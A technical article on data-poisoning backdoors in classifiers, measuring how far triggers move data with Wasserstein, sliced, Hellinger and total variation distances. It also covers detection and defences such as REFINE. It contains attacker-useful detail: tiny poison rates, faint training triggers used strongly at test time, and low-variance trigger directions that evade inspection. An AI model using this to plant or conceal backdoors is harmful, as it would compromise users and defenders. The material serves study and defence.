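# How Far a Backdoor Moves the Data: Distances Between Clean and Triggered Distributions

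## Clean, triggered and poisoned data

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model that makes it misbehave, in a way an attacker chose, on inputs that carry a particular mark, called the trigger. On ordinary inputs the model behaves normally. In a data-poisoning backdoor, the attacker only inserts altered examples into the training data, and the model learns the rule through ordinary training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes backdoor poisoning from availability poisoning, which degrades a model on all inputs, and from targeted poisoning, which changes the model's answer on a few chosen samples. A backdoor can affect any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

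How much the altered data differ from ordinary data depends greatly on which two datasets one compares, and papers on backdoors often conflate several comparisons.

### A sticker on a stop sign

The standard example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg's *BadNets* (2017), which NIST counts as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They started from a system that sorts US traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To its training images they added copies of stop signs with a yellow square the size of a Post-it note near the bottom, labelled as speed-limit signs. The model trained on these images classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained only on clean images. They also photographed a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it, and the model classified it as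 a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Those percentages are the two measures that nearly every paper on backdoors reports. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's target label. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. *BadNets* dealt with images, but *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) uses the same two measures for language models, where an attack succeeds if the output matches what the attacker specified.

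Papers do not always measure success rate the same way. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) leaves out test inputs that already belong to the target class. If those inputs were included, a model that ignored the trigger would still score about 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which studies face recognition, counts a prediction only if the model gives it a probability above 0.85.

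The attacker wants both the attack success rate and clean accuracy to be high. A backdoor that rarely fires is useless, and a buyer who tests the model on held-out data will reject it if ordinary performance is poor. Clean held-out data cannot expose a backdoor that meets both goals, because none of its inputs carry the trigger. Meeting both goals can take very little poison. Chen and colleagues needed about 50 poisoned samples, in a training set of some 600,000, for a success rate above 90%. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, put a small patch on 0.3% of the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered test images, and clean accuracy was 94.7%, the same as for the model trained without poison.

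Four kinds of attack recur in this literature:

- A patch trigger overwrites a few pixels in a fixed place, as the yellow square does.
- A blended trigger, which Chen and colleagues introduced, mixes a faint copy of some fixed picture into the whole image.
- A warping trigger, from Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bends the image slightly and smoothly, so that existing pixels move and nothing new appears.
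- A clean-label attack leaves labels alone and poisons only examples whose labels look correct to a person.

The last of these, the clean-label attack, is defined by its labels, so it can use any type of trigger. It is also harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues restricted a patch attack to correctly labelled images, it failed, with only one class passing 50% success even at 25% poisoning. The model could recognise those images from their content without relying on the patch. The attack worked once they also altered the images to make them harder to classify. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples, though they assume a less capable attacker.

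### Three distributions

Treating the data as random draws gives a cleaner description. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) does this, and assumes an attacker who can corrupt data but cannot interfere with training. This attacker is weaker than the one in *BadNets*, who trains the model for the victim, or the one in *WaNet*, who also controls training.

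Let P be the clean distribution, the source of ordinary inputs with their true labels. Let η be the trigger, written as a vector that the attacker adds to an input, and let ρ be the poison rate. Each training example then arises as follows:

1. Draw an input x and its true label y from P.
2. Toss a biased coin that lands heads with probability ρ.
3. On tails, leave the example as it is.
4. On heads, replace x by x + η and replace y by the target label.
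5. Pass the example to the learner, without the result of the toss.

The examples that came up heads follow the triggered distribution, Q. Those that came up tails follow P. The learner receives a shuffled pile of both, which follows the poisoned mixture

M = (1−ρ)P + ρQ.

With 50,000 training examples and ρ = 1%, the pile holds about 500 triggered examples, give or take 22 or so from the luck of the coin. (Experimenters often fix the number instead, which makes no difference to the argument.)

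Adding the same η to every input is an idealisation, and most real triggers fit it only roughly. A patch replaces the pixels beneath it, so the size of the change depends on the image. Blending moves each image part of the way towards a fixed picture, so some images move further than others. With warping, the change depends entirely on the image. Q is still well defined for such triggers as the distribution of clean inputs after the attacker alters them, but no single η describes the change. Results proved for constant triggers carry over to these other triggers only by analogy.

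In a second experiment, on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They had first checked that this corner is always dark in the clean images, so overwriting the pixel is exactly the same as adding a constant.

### Which data against which

That corner pixel also shows why it matters which distributions are compared. Suppose the attacker uses it at ρ = 1%. The pixel is then never bright under P, always bright under Q, and bright in one image out of a hundred under M. So the training set as a whole has barely changed, but anyone who knows to check that pixel can identify every triggered input.

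Nothing here is special to pixels. For any property A that an example may have, the formula for M gives

M(A) − P(A) = ρ(Q(A) − P(A)),

where P(A) is the probability of the property under P, and likewise for the others. The difference in brackets cannot exceed 1 in size. Whatever an inspector counts, its frequency in the poisoned data is therefore within ρ of its frequency in clean data, however garish the trigger. "The poisoned data are close to the clean data" is true of every attack with a small poison rate, if it refers to M. Read as a statement about Q, it may be badly false.

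Someone who inspects a training set to judge whether it looks right as a whole is comparing P with M. Finding individual poisoned examples is a different task. It requires deciding whether each example came from P or Q, and ρ affects this only by making examples from Q rare. Turner and colleagues showed that, with a small set of clean data, some poisoned examples can be found even when the overall shift is only 0.2%. They poisoned 100 of 50,000 training examples in the ordinary way, with wrong labels. They then trained a classifier on 1,024 examples known to be clean and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each label fitted its image. The 300 worst-fitting examples included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

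The comparison between P and Q is also the relevant one when screening inputs to a deployed model. It does not depend on the poison rate ρ, so an attacker who halves ρ makes the training set look cleaner but does not make a triggered input any harder to detect.

A third comparison, between the poisoned training examples and the triggered test inputs, checks whether the attacker later uses the same trigger that the model learned. The definition of Q above assumes the two triggers are the same. If they differ, there are two triggered distributions, one inside M and one at test time, and a distance measured on the first may not hold for the second.

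The mismatch can make an attack fail. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) trained models with a 3-by-3-pixel patch as the trigger. When they moved the patch two or three pixels in the test images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. Flipping each test image left to right cut the rate to about 1%, but training on randomly flipped and shrunken poisoned images brought it back to 100%. Dimming the patch also sharply lowered the success rate, while brightening it made little difference.

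That asymmetry is useful to an attacker, who can train with a faint trigger and use a strong one at test time. Chen and colleagues blended a picture of sunglasses into 57 training images at 20% strength, then used it at full strength at test time, and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Tajalli and colleagues found the same asymmetry in several later attacks. In one of them, Narcissus, the change to a CIFAR-10 image is about three times as large at test time as in training, measured by Euclidean length. Reporting only the training-time figure for such an attack understates how much it changes images at test time.

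*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines separate distributions of triggers for training and testing. It measures the "trigger generalization gap", which is how much the success rate falls from the trained trigger to unfamiliar ones. The gap can be small. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that models respond to alternative triggers even after a defender has trained away the original one. The location results of Li and colleagues are therefore better read as applying to simple patches in a fixed position than as a general law.

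### Inputs, labels and representations

Each of these comparisons also requires choosing what counts as a data point. It can be the input alone, the input with its label, or the latent representation, which is the vector of activations that a network computes for the input at a hidden layer.

Labels matter most in the training set. A photograph of a stop sign with a yellow square on it is slightly odd, but labelling it "speed limit" is plainly wrong. The ranking by Turner and colleagues worked because of errors of that kind. A relabelling attack and a clean-label attack with the same patch can look much alike when only the inputs are compared, but including the labels distinguishes them. At test time, inputs have no true labels attached, so a screener has only the input and what the model computes from it.

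Wang and colleagues point out that x in their set-up may be a representation from inside a network. The definitions of P, Q and M then stay the same, but the distances between them may change. Tajalli and colleagues compared ten attacks and found that patch and blended triggers tend to leave a small to moderate trace in the image and a large one in the network's representations. Attacks designed to hide in the representations did leave small traces there, but they succeeded less reliably.

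Distances between representations also depend on the network that computes them. If the network never learned the backdoor, it processes triggered inputs much like clean ones, and the two distributions overlap. On one architecture in that study, BppAttack left almost no gap between clean and triggered representations, but its success rate was only 3.47%. A small distance can therefore mean that the attack failed, so it is worth reporting only alongside the success rate.

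### Stealth, and for whom

Papers routinely call their attacks stealthy, but the word is meaningless without a stated observer. Tajalli and colleagues define ideal stealth as the difficulty of telling a backdoored system from a benign one under all relevant inspections. They concede that nobody can measure it, because no finite list of tests covers every possible inspection. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) similarly argues that detecting backdoored examples without any assumptions is ill-defined, so every defence assumes something about the data or the attack. Stealth here therefore means how hard an attack is for a stated observer to detect. Stating the observer means specifying which data they see, whether they have clean data for comparison, and what they use to tell the two apart.

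The warping trigger shows how much the distance between clean and triggered data depends on the observer. Nguyen and Tran asked people to sort triggered images from clean ones. The inspectors mistook 38.6% of warped images for clean, against 8.7% of patched ones, so warping is much the stealthier trigger for a human observer. People can still detect it, though. Counting the clean images they wrongly flagged, the inspectors erred on 28.0% of the images in the warping test, where guessing would give 50%. Nguyen and Tran remark that machines are excellent at recognising subtle warps, and measurements by Tajalli and colleagues support this for an observer who can read a backdoored network's representations. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned, their measure of the shift between clean and triggered representations was 1.83 for warping and 2.01 for the patch.

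## Wasserstein distance: how far a trigger moves the inputs

A warp changes nearly every pixel of an image a little, while a patch changes a few pixels a lot. Wasserstein distance measures both changes on one scale, by how far the data must move to turn the clean distribution into the triggered one. In this section, P and Q are distributions of inputs without labels, and T(x) is the triggered version of an input x. For a constant trigger, T(x) = x + η.

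### Moving one pile onto another

In 1781 the French mathematician Gaspard Monge asked how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of equal volume with the least effort. He wanted a map that sends all the sand at one spot to a single destination. *Statistical Optimal Transport* (Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2024) explains why this requirement is too strict. If all the sand sits at one point and the ditch has two holes, no such map exists, because the sand has to split. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich allowed splitting in 1942. Turning P into the poisoned mixture M also requires splitting, because a share ρ of the probability at each input has to move while the rest stays put.

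Kantorovich's transport plans go by the name of couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution γ of pairs (x, y) in which x on its own follows P and y on its own follows Q. The p-Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest one,

W_p(P,Q) = min over couplings γ of (E‖x − y‖^p)^(1/p),

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length and p is at least 1. For p = 1 this is the average distance travelled. For p = 2 it is the root mean square, which gives long journeys more weight, so W₁ never exceeds W₂. (If every move costs 1 whatever its length, the same minimum gives total variation distance.)

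W₁ also has a second, "dual" formula, which uses functions instead of plans. Call a function L-Lipschitz if its values at two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between those inputs. Then

W₁(P,Q) = the largest value of E_P f − E_Q f over all 1-Lipschitz functions f.

For any 1-Lipschitz function f and any coupling of the two distributions, f(x) − f(y) is at most ‖x − y‖, so the difference between the averages of f cannot exceed the average distance under the coupling. Chewi and colleagues prove the harder part, that the largest such difference equals the smallest such average distance. Any coupling therefore gives an upper bound on W₁, and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound.

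### Bounds from the trigger itself

The attacker has already supplied a plan: pair every clean input with its own triggered version. This is a valid coupling, because T(x) follows Q whenever x follows P. The cheapest plan can only cost the same or less, so

W_p(P,Q) ≤ (E‖T(x) − x‖^p)^(1/p).

For p = 1 the right-hand side is just the average size of the trigger.

Sometimes the true distance is much smaller. Suppose the trigger flips each image left to right, and the clean data contain every picture exactly as often as its mirror image. Each image then moves a long way, but Q is the same distribution as P and the distance is zero. (It would also be a hopeless trigger, since nothing would tell a flipped image from a clean one.)

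With a constant trigger η there is no such gap, and W_p(P,Q) = ‖η‖ for every p. Under any coupling of P and Q, the average of y − x is the difference between the two means, which is η. The average length of a set of vectors is at least the length of their average, so every coupling moves the data by at least ‖η‖ on average. Hence W_p ≥ W₁ ≥ ‖η‖. The attacker's own pairing moves every input by exactly ‖η‖, so W_p is also at most ‖η‖.

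For p = 2, an identity given by Chewi and colleagues leads to the same result. W₂² equals the squared distance between the means plus the W₂² between the two distributions after both are centred. A constant trigger shifts only the mean, so the second term is zero and W₂ equals the distance between the means.

The argument from means also gives a lower bound for triggers that vary from image to image:

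‖E T(x) − E x‖ ≤ W₁(P,Q) ≤ E‖T(x) − x‖.

The trigger in the handwritten-digit experiment of Gu and colleagues is a single bright pixel in the corner. With brightness running from 0 to 1, this trigger has length 1, so W_p(P,Q) = 1. The largest possible distance between two 28-by-28 images on this scale is 28. If an attacker lit the pixel to only 0.01, W_p would shrink to 0.01, but that pixel would still distinguish every triggered image from the clean ones.

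A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size used in CIFAR-10, consists of 3,072 numbers. With each number scaled from 0 to 1, two such images can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart. A 3-by-3 patch overwrites 27 of those numbers, so it moves an image by at most √27, or about 5.2. Blending in a fixed picture at 10% strength moves an image by at most a tenth of the maximum distance, or about 5.5.

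### What the poison rate does

All of this concerns P against Q. The learner receives M, in which only a share ρ of the examples carry the trigger, and the dual formula shows at once what that does to W₁. For any function f,

E_P f − E_M f = ρ(E_P f − E_Q f).

The best f for one side is therefore the best f for the other, and W₁(P,M) = ρ·W₁(P,Q) exactly.

For other values of p, a coupling does the work. Leave a share 1−ρ of the probability where it is, at no cost, and move the remaining ρ by the cheapest plan from P to Q. The average of ‖x − y‖^p is then ρ·W_p(P,Q)^p, and taking the p-th root gives

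W_p(P,M) ≤ ρ^(1/p)·W_p(P,Q).

Suppose a trigger has an average size of 2.37 and the attacker poisons 1% of the data. Then W₁(P,M) is at most 0.01 × 2.37 = 0.0237. If the trigger's size hardly varies between images, so that its root mean square is also about 2.37, then W₂(P,M) is at most √0.01 × 2.37 = 0.237. This bound is ten times larger for the same data, so a W₁ from one paper and a W₂ from another are not comparable. As p grows, ρ^(1/p) tends to 1, so for large p the bound barely depends on ρ, the fraction of examples poisoned.

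Some distributions reach the worst-case factor ρ^(1/p). If every clean input is the same point and every triggered input is another point, W_p(P,M) equals ρ^(1/p) times the distance between them, as an example in Chewi and colleagues confirms. W₂ can be smaller when the data fill the space between clean and triggered inputs. Because W₂ squares distances, moving many points a short way contributes less than moving a few points the whole way, for the same total distance. For a constant trigger, the means still differ by ρ‖η‖, so the distance is at least that large. With ‖η‖ = 2.37 and ρ = 1%, W₂(P,M) lies between 0.0237 and 0.237.

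### What a small distance guarantees about a model

A trained model assigns probability g(x) to the attacker's target label on input x. If g is L-Lipschitz, the dual formula implies that its average differs by at most L·W₁(P,Q) between clean and triggered inputs, and by at most ρ·L·W₁(P,Q) between clean inputs and the mixture.

Nearly the same bound holds for expected loss. The loss depends on the true label as well as the input, so each image must keep its own label when the two distributions are compared. If the loss is L-Lipschitz in the input for every label, pairing each example with its triggered version shows that the expected loss changes by at most L·E‖T(x) − x‖, or ρ times that for the mixture. So a small trigger cannot change the average loss much if the model is fixed and responds smoothly to its inputs, and the labels stay correct.

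The bound doesn't cover a model trained on the poisoned data, because it assumes a fixed f. Training on M produces a different f and also uses the attacker's labels, which a distance between inputs ignores. Extending the guarantee would require showing that training is stable, meaning that a small change in the data causes only a small change in the trained model. Backdoors are fairly direct evidence that training often isn't stable. Tajalli and colleagues ran most of their attacks on CIFAR-10 at two poison rates. With the same trigger, W₁(P,M) shrinks in proportion to the poison rate, but the success rates barely fall.

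| Trigger | Change in poison rate | W₁(P,M) falls to | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5% to 0.3% | 6% of its earlier value | 100% to 100% |
| Blended | 5% to 0.3% | 6% of its earlier value | 99.8% to 94.8% |
| Warping | 5% to 2% | 40% of its earlier value | 98.5% to 95.3% |

The patch attack loses nothing. Moving the data further does not reliably help the attacker, either. Adap-Patch, an attack in the same study, uses patches designed to leave little trace in the network's representations. With the same trigger, raising the poison rate from 0.3% to 5% makes W₁(P,M) about seventeen times as large. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate on triggered images fell from 92.2% at the lower rate to 30.1% at the higher. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes, it rose from 2.98% to 66.7%.

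Once the backdoored model exists, however, it is a fixed function like any other, and the bound applies to it. Read backwards, it becomes a statement about the model. If the average of g rises by J between clean and triggered inputs, then

L ≥ J / W₁(P,Q).

With ten equally common classes, a well-behaved model gives the target label an average probability of about 0.1 on clean inputs. If a backdoor raises that to nearly 1 with a trigger of size 2.37, then L is at least 0.9/2.37, or about 0.38. A trigger of size 0.1 would force L up to 9. The less the attacker moves the inputs, the steeper the model has to be somewhere. (The argument needs probabilities. A predicted label flips at a threshold, so the attack success rate is not the average of a Lipschitz function.)

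A slope of 0.38 is not unusual enough to serve as a test for backdoors. Clean models can be steep too, since they are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are small input changes computed to fool a model. The inequality is more useful as a limit on the attacker. If a defender could train a model whose L stayed below 0.1, a trigger of size 2.37 could raise the average target probability by at most 0.24. The inequality does not determine whether such a model would still classify clean images well.

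### A defence built on a Wasserstein bound

Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE*, use W₁ in the theory behind a defence. Their defender has bought a model that may contain a backdoor, cannot change its weights, and holds some unlabelled clean data. What the defender can do is alter each input before the model receives it. Let x̃ be the altered input, f the network's representation, and F the class probabilities that a final step, the softmax function, computes from f. With K classes, their theorem is

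E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ 2α√K·W₁(μ, μ̃),

where μ and μ̃ are the distributions of f(x) and f(x̃), and α is the largest ratio between the probability density of x̃ given x and its density overall. The W₁ here compares representations before and after the defender's alteration. It is not a distance between clean and triggered inputs.

They use the bound to explain why earlier defences of this type fall short. Such a defence doesn't change what the model's outputs mean, so it must keep the representations roughly where they were to preserve accuracy. W₁ is then small, and the model's answer to a triggered input stays close to the one the attacker wanted. Their experiments show this trade-off. ShrinkPad, which shrinks an image and pads the border, cut the success rate of a patch attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 13.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 84.5%.

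REFINE avoids the trade-off by shuffling the classes. The defender fixes a random relabelling of the outputs and trains a second network to redraw each image so that the original model gives the right answer under the new labels. The representations can then move far without loss of accuracy. Against the same patch attack, REFINE reduced the success rate to 0.78%, while clean accuracy fell only to 90.4%. In separate runs without the relabelling, the patch attack still succeeded 70.8% of the time and the warping attack 99.5%.

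The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample has only two inputs, a and b, equally common, and an alteration that swaps them. The representations have the same distribution before and after the swap, so W₁ is 0, α is 2, and the right-hand side is 0. But if the model classifies a and b differently, every prediction changes. The error in the proof is to treat the two classes chosen for each pair of inputs as the same two classes for all pairs.

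A simpler inequality does hold. Softmax is 1-Lipschitz, so E‖F(x) − F(x̃)‖ ≤ E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖, where the average displacement of the representations replaces W₁. This supports the same reasoning about earlier defences, that a prediction changes little if its representation moves little. But the bound is only an upper limit, so a large displacement allows the prediction to change without guaranteeing that it will. The evidence that REFINE works therefore comes from its experiments.

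### Estimating the distance from samples

Everyone who measures these distances has samples rather than the distributions themselves. The obvious method is to compute W₁ between the two samples, and in high dimension it works very badly. Let P_n be the distribution that puts equal weight on n random draws from P. For data in a d-dimensional unit cube, with d at least 3, Chewi and colleagues show that

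E W₁(P_n, P) ≤ C·√d·n^(−1/d)

for some constant C, and that no estimator can improve the n^(−1/d) rate for every distribution. *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) arrives at the same exponent for d-dimensional distributions in general.

The reason is that n points cannot cover a large space. If we cut the cube into 2n equal cells, at least n contain no sample point. If P is spread evenly, those empty cells hold at least half of its probability, which must be moved to reach the sample.

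Halving the error takes 2^d times as many samples, or 1,024 times as many for d = 10. For CIFAR-10 images, with d = 3,072, the factor n^(−1/d) is 1 for a single image and 0.9965 for all 50,000. The actual error falls faster than this, because the rate depends on the dimension of the set the images occupy, and photographs occupy a set of much lower dimension than the full pixel space. But even if the images varied in only 30 independent ways, 50,000 samples would reduce the factor only to 0.70. Two samples of clean images would therefore look far apart, and sampling error would hide a shift of 0.0237.

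A researcher who has the trigger can avoid the problem by computing T(x) for each x and averaging ‖T(x) − x‖ over the resulting pairs. This average estimates the upper bound on W₁ directly. Each pair contributes a single number, so the error shrinks as n^(−1/2) in any dimension, and there is no transport problem to solve. For a constant trigger, the average equals W₁ exactly. A defender who has only separate sets of clean and suspect images cannot use this method because the images are not paired.

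Sliced Wasserstein distance is the usual alternative in that situation. Choose a direction θ, a vector of length 1, and project every input onto it, so that each becomes a single number. On a line the cheapest plan keeps things in order: sort both samples and match smallest with smallest, next with next. Repeat for many random directions and average:

SW_p(P,Q) = (average over θ of W_p(θ·P, θ·Q)^p)^(1/p),

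where θ·P is the distribution of the projected inputs. The sampling error of SW₁ shrinks as n^(−1/2) for data in a ball of fixed size, because every individual problem is one-dimensional. Nietert, Sadhu and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Robustness, and Computational Guarantees for Sliced Wasserstein Distances*, work out the constants for log-concave distributions, a family that includes the Gaussians. For the average over directions, the constant depends on the data's largest spread in any one direction and not on d. They also find that the error from using a finite number of random directions can fall as the dimension rises. *Dimension-free Convergence Rate in Sliced Wasserstein Distance for Empirical Measures* (2026) studies rates of this kind for Markov processes, in which each draw depends on the one before.

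The sliced distance is also more robust to contaminated data, which matters when recovering the clean distribution P from a poisoned training set. If an attacker can replace a share ε of the data and P has bounded covariance, the worst-case error in estimating P under ordinary W₁ is of order √d·√ε. Nietert and colleagues show that the factor √d disappears under the sliced distance. For ε = 1% and d = 3,072, the errors are roughly 5.5 under W₁ and 0.1 under the sliced distance, ignoring constants.

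However, a sliced distance can be very small even when the trigger is large. A constant trigger η shifts the projection onto θ by θ·η, and in high dimension a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given vector. Averaging the squared shift gives SW₂(P,Q) = ‖η‖/√d. For ‖η‖ = 2.37 and d = 3,072, that is 0.043, although W₂ is 2.37. *Backdoor Attack with Imperceptible Input and Latent Modification* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2021) addresses the same weakness in an attack based on a sliced distance between representations, by choosing directions from the classifier instead of at random.

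Using the direction with the largest distance, instead of averaging over directions, solves this for constant triggers. This "max-sliced" distance uses the direction of η and returns the full 2.37. But the search for that direction can get stuck. For the fast method in common use, Nietert and colleagues prove a guarantee only for local solutions. They prove that an alternative method is consistent, but the number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the dimension. The max-sliced distance also needs more samples as the data vary in more directions.

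### Pixel distance and what people notice

Everything above measures movement as Euclidean distance between pixel values, but a small distance does not guarantee that a trigger is invisible. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that rotating or shifting an image slightly makes almost no difference to a person but can produce a large pixel distance, while some changes with a small pixel distance are obvious.

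Length ignores how a change is spread across the image. A 3-by-3 square in which each of the 27 colour values changes by 0.53 is a glaring mark with a length of about 2.8. A faint haze that changes all 3,072 values by 0.05 has the same length. Other norms would rank the two differently. Tajalli and colleagues found that small patches can score low on measures that add up the change over all pixels, but score very high when the measure is the largest change in any one pixel. Length also depends on resolution, so doubling the width and height of an image doubles the Euclidean length of a blended trigger that looks exactly the same.

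Choosing a better norm does not seem to be enough. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) tested people on small changes to images and found that no pixel norm fitted their perception. Neither did structural similarity (a standard index of image quality), distances between neural-network representations, or earth mover's distance (another name for W₁). But *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that one network-based distance, LPIPS, tracked how easily people spotted altered images and did better than Euclidean distance even when the network was untrained. The two results are compatible, because a distance can do better than Euclidean distance and still fit perception poorly.

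The definition of W_p works with any distance between inputs, so LPIPS can replace Euclidean distance. The average LPIPS change that a trigger makes would still be an upper bound on W₁, and poisoning a fraction ρ of the data would still multiply that W₁ by ρ. The exact value for constant triggers would no longer be guaranteed, because its proof depends on averaging vectors.

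## Hellinger and total variation distance: how much the distributions overlap

A trigger that faintly lights one corner pixel barely changes the Wasserstein distance, even though the pixel identifies every triggered image. Total variation distance and Hellinger distance do reflect it, because they measure only how much the two distributions overlap, not how far the data moved. As before, P and Q are distributions of inputs without labels unless stated otherwise, and their densities are p and q.

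### Two measures of overlap

Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event:

TV(P,Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

As Devroye, Mehrabian and Reddad (2018), in *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians*, point out, the event "p is larger than q" achieves the maximum. It follows that

TV(P,Q) = ½∫|p − q| = 1 − ∫min(p,q).

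The last integral is the area under both density curves at once. TV is therefore 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

TV also limits how accurately a detector can tell P from Q. Suppose an input is equally likely to come from either distribution, and an observer who knows both has to guess which. The best rule is to guess Q wherever q is larger, and it is right with probability (1 + TV)/2. If TV is 0.5, no detector that sees only the input can be more than 75% accurate.

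Hellinger distance measures overlap with a geometric mean in place of the minimum:

H²(P,Q) = 1 − ∫√(pq) = ½∫(√p − √q)².

The Hellinger distance H also runs from 0 to 1, though some textbooks drop the ½, so that H² runs from 0 to 2. H does not translate into a detection rate as simply as TV does, but it is often easier to calculate. For data made of independent parts, 1 − H² for the whole is the product of the 1 − H² values for the parts, while TV has no such rule.

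The two distances constrain each other through

H² ≤ TV ≤ √2·H.

The left side holds because √(pq) is never smaller than min(p,q), so ∫√(pq) is at least ∫min(p,q). For the right side, factor |p − q| into |√p − √q|·(√p + √q). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the integral of a product by the square roots of the two integrated squares, which gives

TV ≤ ½·√(∫(√p − √q)²)·√(∫(√p + √q)²) = ½·√(2H²)·√(4 − 2H²) = H√(2 − H²) ≤ √2·H.

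Total variation distance (TV) and Hellinger distance (H) approach 0 together and approach 1 together. Between those extremes, a single value of H allows a wide range of TV values. For example, if H² = 0.04, TV can be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.28.

### Why the length of the move drops out

Both formulas compare p and q at the same point and ignore the distance between points. If two distributions don't overlap, TV and H equal 1, whether the gap between them is 0.01 or 28. Rescaling pixel values from 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies every Wasserstein distance by 255 but doesn't change TV or H.

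Devroye and colleagues give the general rule that applying the same function to clean and triggered inputs never raises TV, and that an invertible function leaves it unchanged. So the TV between a network's representations of clean and triggered inputs is at most the TV between the inputs. A function that is not invertible can erase the separation. If someone saves the digit images with 256 grey levels, a corner pixel lit to 0.001 rounds to black, and TV falls from 1 to 0. A pixel lit to 0.01 does not round to black.

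Couplings made it easy to bound Wasserstein distance from above, but they help much less with TV. TV is the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the two paired inputs differ. Pairing each clean image with its triggered version, as the attacker does, therefore shows only that TV is at most the fraction of images the trigger changes, which is usually 1.

If no two inputs are more than D apart, TV and Wasserstein distance satisfy W₁ ≤ D·TV, because a transport plan can leave the overlapping probability in place and move the rest by at most D. For CIFAR-10-sized images, D is about 55, so a trigger with W₁ = 2.37 must have a TV of at least 0.043. This bound is weak, and the faint corner pixel shows that there is no general bound in the other direction.

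### A shifted Gaussian

Nobody has a formula for the density of photographs, so the overlap has to come from a model. The standard one is a Gaussian with covariance Σ and a constant trigger η. Both distances then depend on η only through its Mahalanobis length,

m = √(ηᵀΣ⁻¹η),

which is the size of the trigger in units of the data's own spread. In one dimension m is |η| divided by the standard deviation. In more dimensions, divide each component of η along the data's principal axes by the standard deviation there, and take the length of the result. Then

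H²(P,Q) = 1 − exp(−m²/8) and TV(P,Q) = 2Φ(m/2) − 1,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

These formulas can be derived by first multiplying every input by Σ^(−1/2), which is invertible and so doesn't change the overlap. The data then has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the trigger becomes a vector of length m. The two distributions differ only along that vector, so the problem reduces to two bell curves centred at 0 and m, which cross at m/2. The share of the clean curve below the crossing is Φ(m/2), the share of the triggered curve below it is 1 − Φ(m/2), and TV is the difference. For H, the square root of the product of the two curves is another bell curve, centred at m/2 and scaled down by exp(−m²/8).

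| Mahalanobis length m | H² | TV | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 52% |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 84% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 99.9% |

Suppose the data is two-dimensional with covariance diag(3, 1/2), so the variance is 3 along the wide axis and 1/2 along the narrow one. The attacker has a trigger of length 1 and can point it in any direction.

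| Direction of trigger | W | m² | H² | TV | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide axis | 1 | 1/3 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 61% |
| Diagonal | 1 | 7/6 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Narrow axis | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 76% |

The inputs move the same distance in all three rows. Along the wide axis, ordinary inputs have a standard deviation of 1.73, so a shift of 1 is hard to tell from that variation. Along the narrow axis the standard deviation is 0.71, so the same shift stands out. A trigger along the wide axis would need a length of √6, or about 2.45, to produce the same separation as the narrow-axis trigger. The direction also affects whether the model learns the backdoor. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives the lowest-variance direction as the attacker's best choice for models trained with squared loss.

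### Directions that the clean data never use

Suppose the trigger points along the narrow axis and has length 0.01, so W is 0.01 whatever the variance on that axis. With the narrow variance at 1/2, TV is about 0.006, and the trigger is nearly undetectable. If the standard deviation on that axis shrinks to 0.01, m is 1 and TV rises to 0.38. At a standard deviation of 0.001, m is 10 and H² is 0.999996.

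When the variance reaches zero, the clean data lie on a line and the trigger moves them to a parallel line. The two lines never meet, so H and TV are exactly 1 for a trigger of any length above zero. The always-dark corner pixel is a direction with zero variance. Wang and colleagues similarly conclude that an attack can succeed with an arbitrarily small trigger when the clean data lie in a subspace. A trigger that stays inside the subspace has no such advantage, and its m depends on the spread of the data there.

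Photographs are not Gaussian, but half of this carries over to data of any shape. For a constant trigger and any clean distribution with covariance Σ,

TV(P,Q) ≥ m²/(m² + 4).

The proof projects the inputs onto the direction Σ⁻¹η. Scale and centre the projected value f so that it has variance 1 under both distributions, mean −m/2 under P and mean m/2 under Q. By Cauchy–Schwarz,

m² = (∫f(q − p))² ≤ ∫f²(p + q) · ∫(q − p)²/(p + q).

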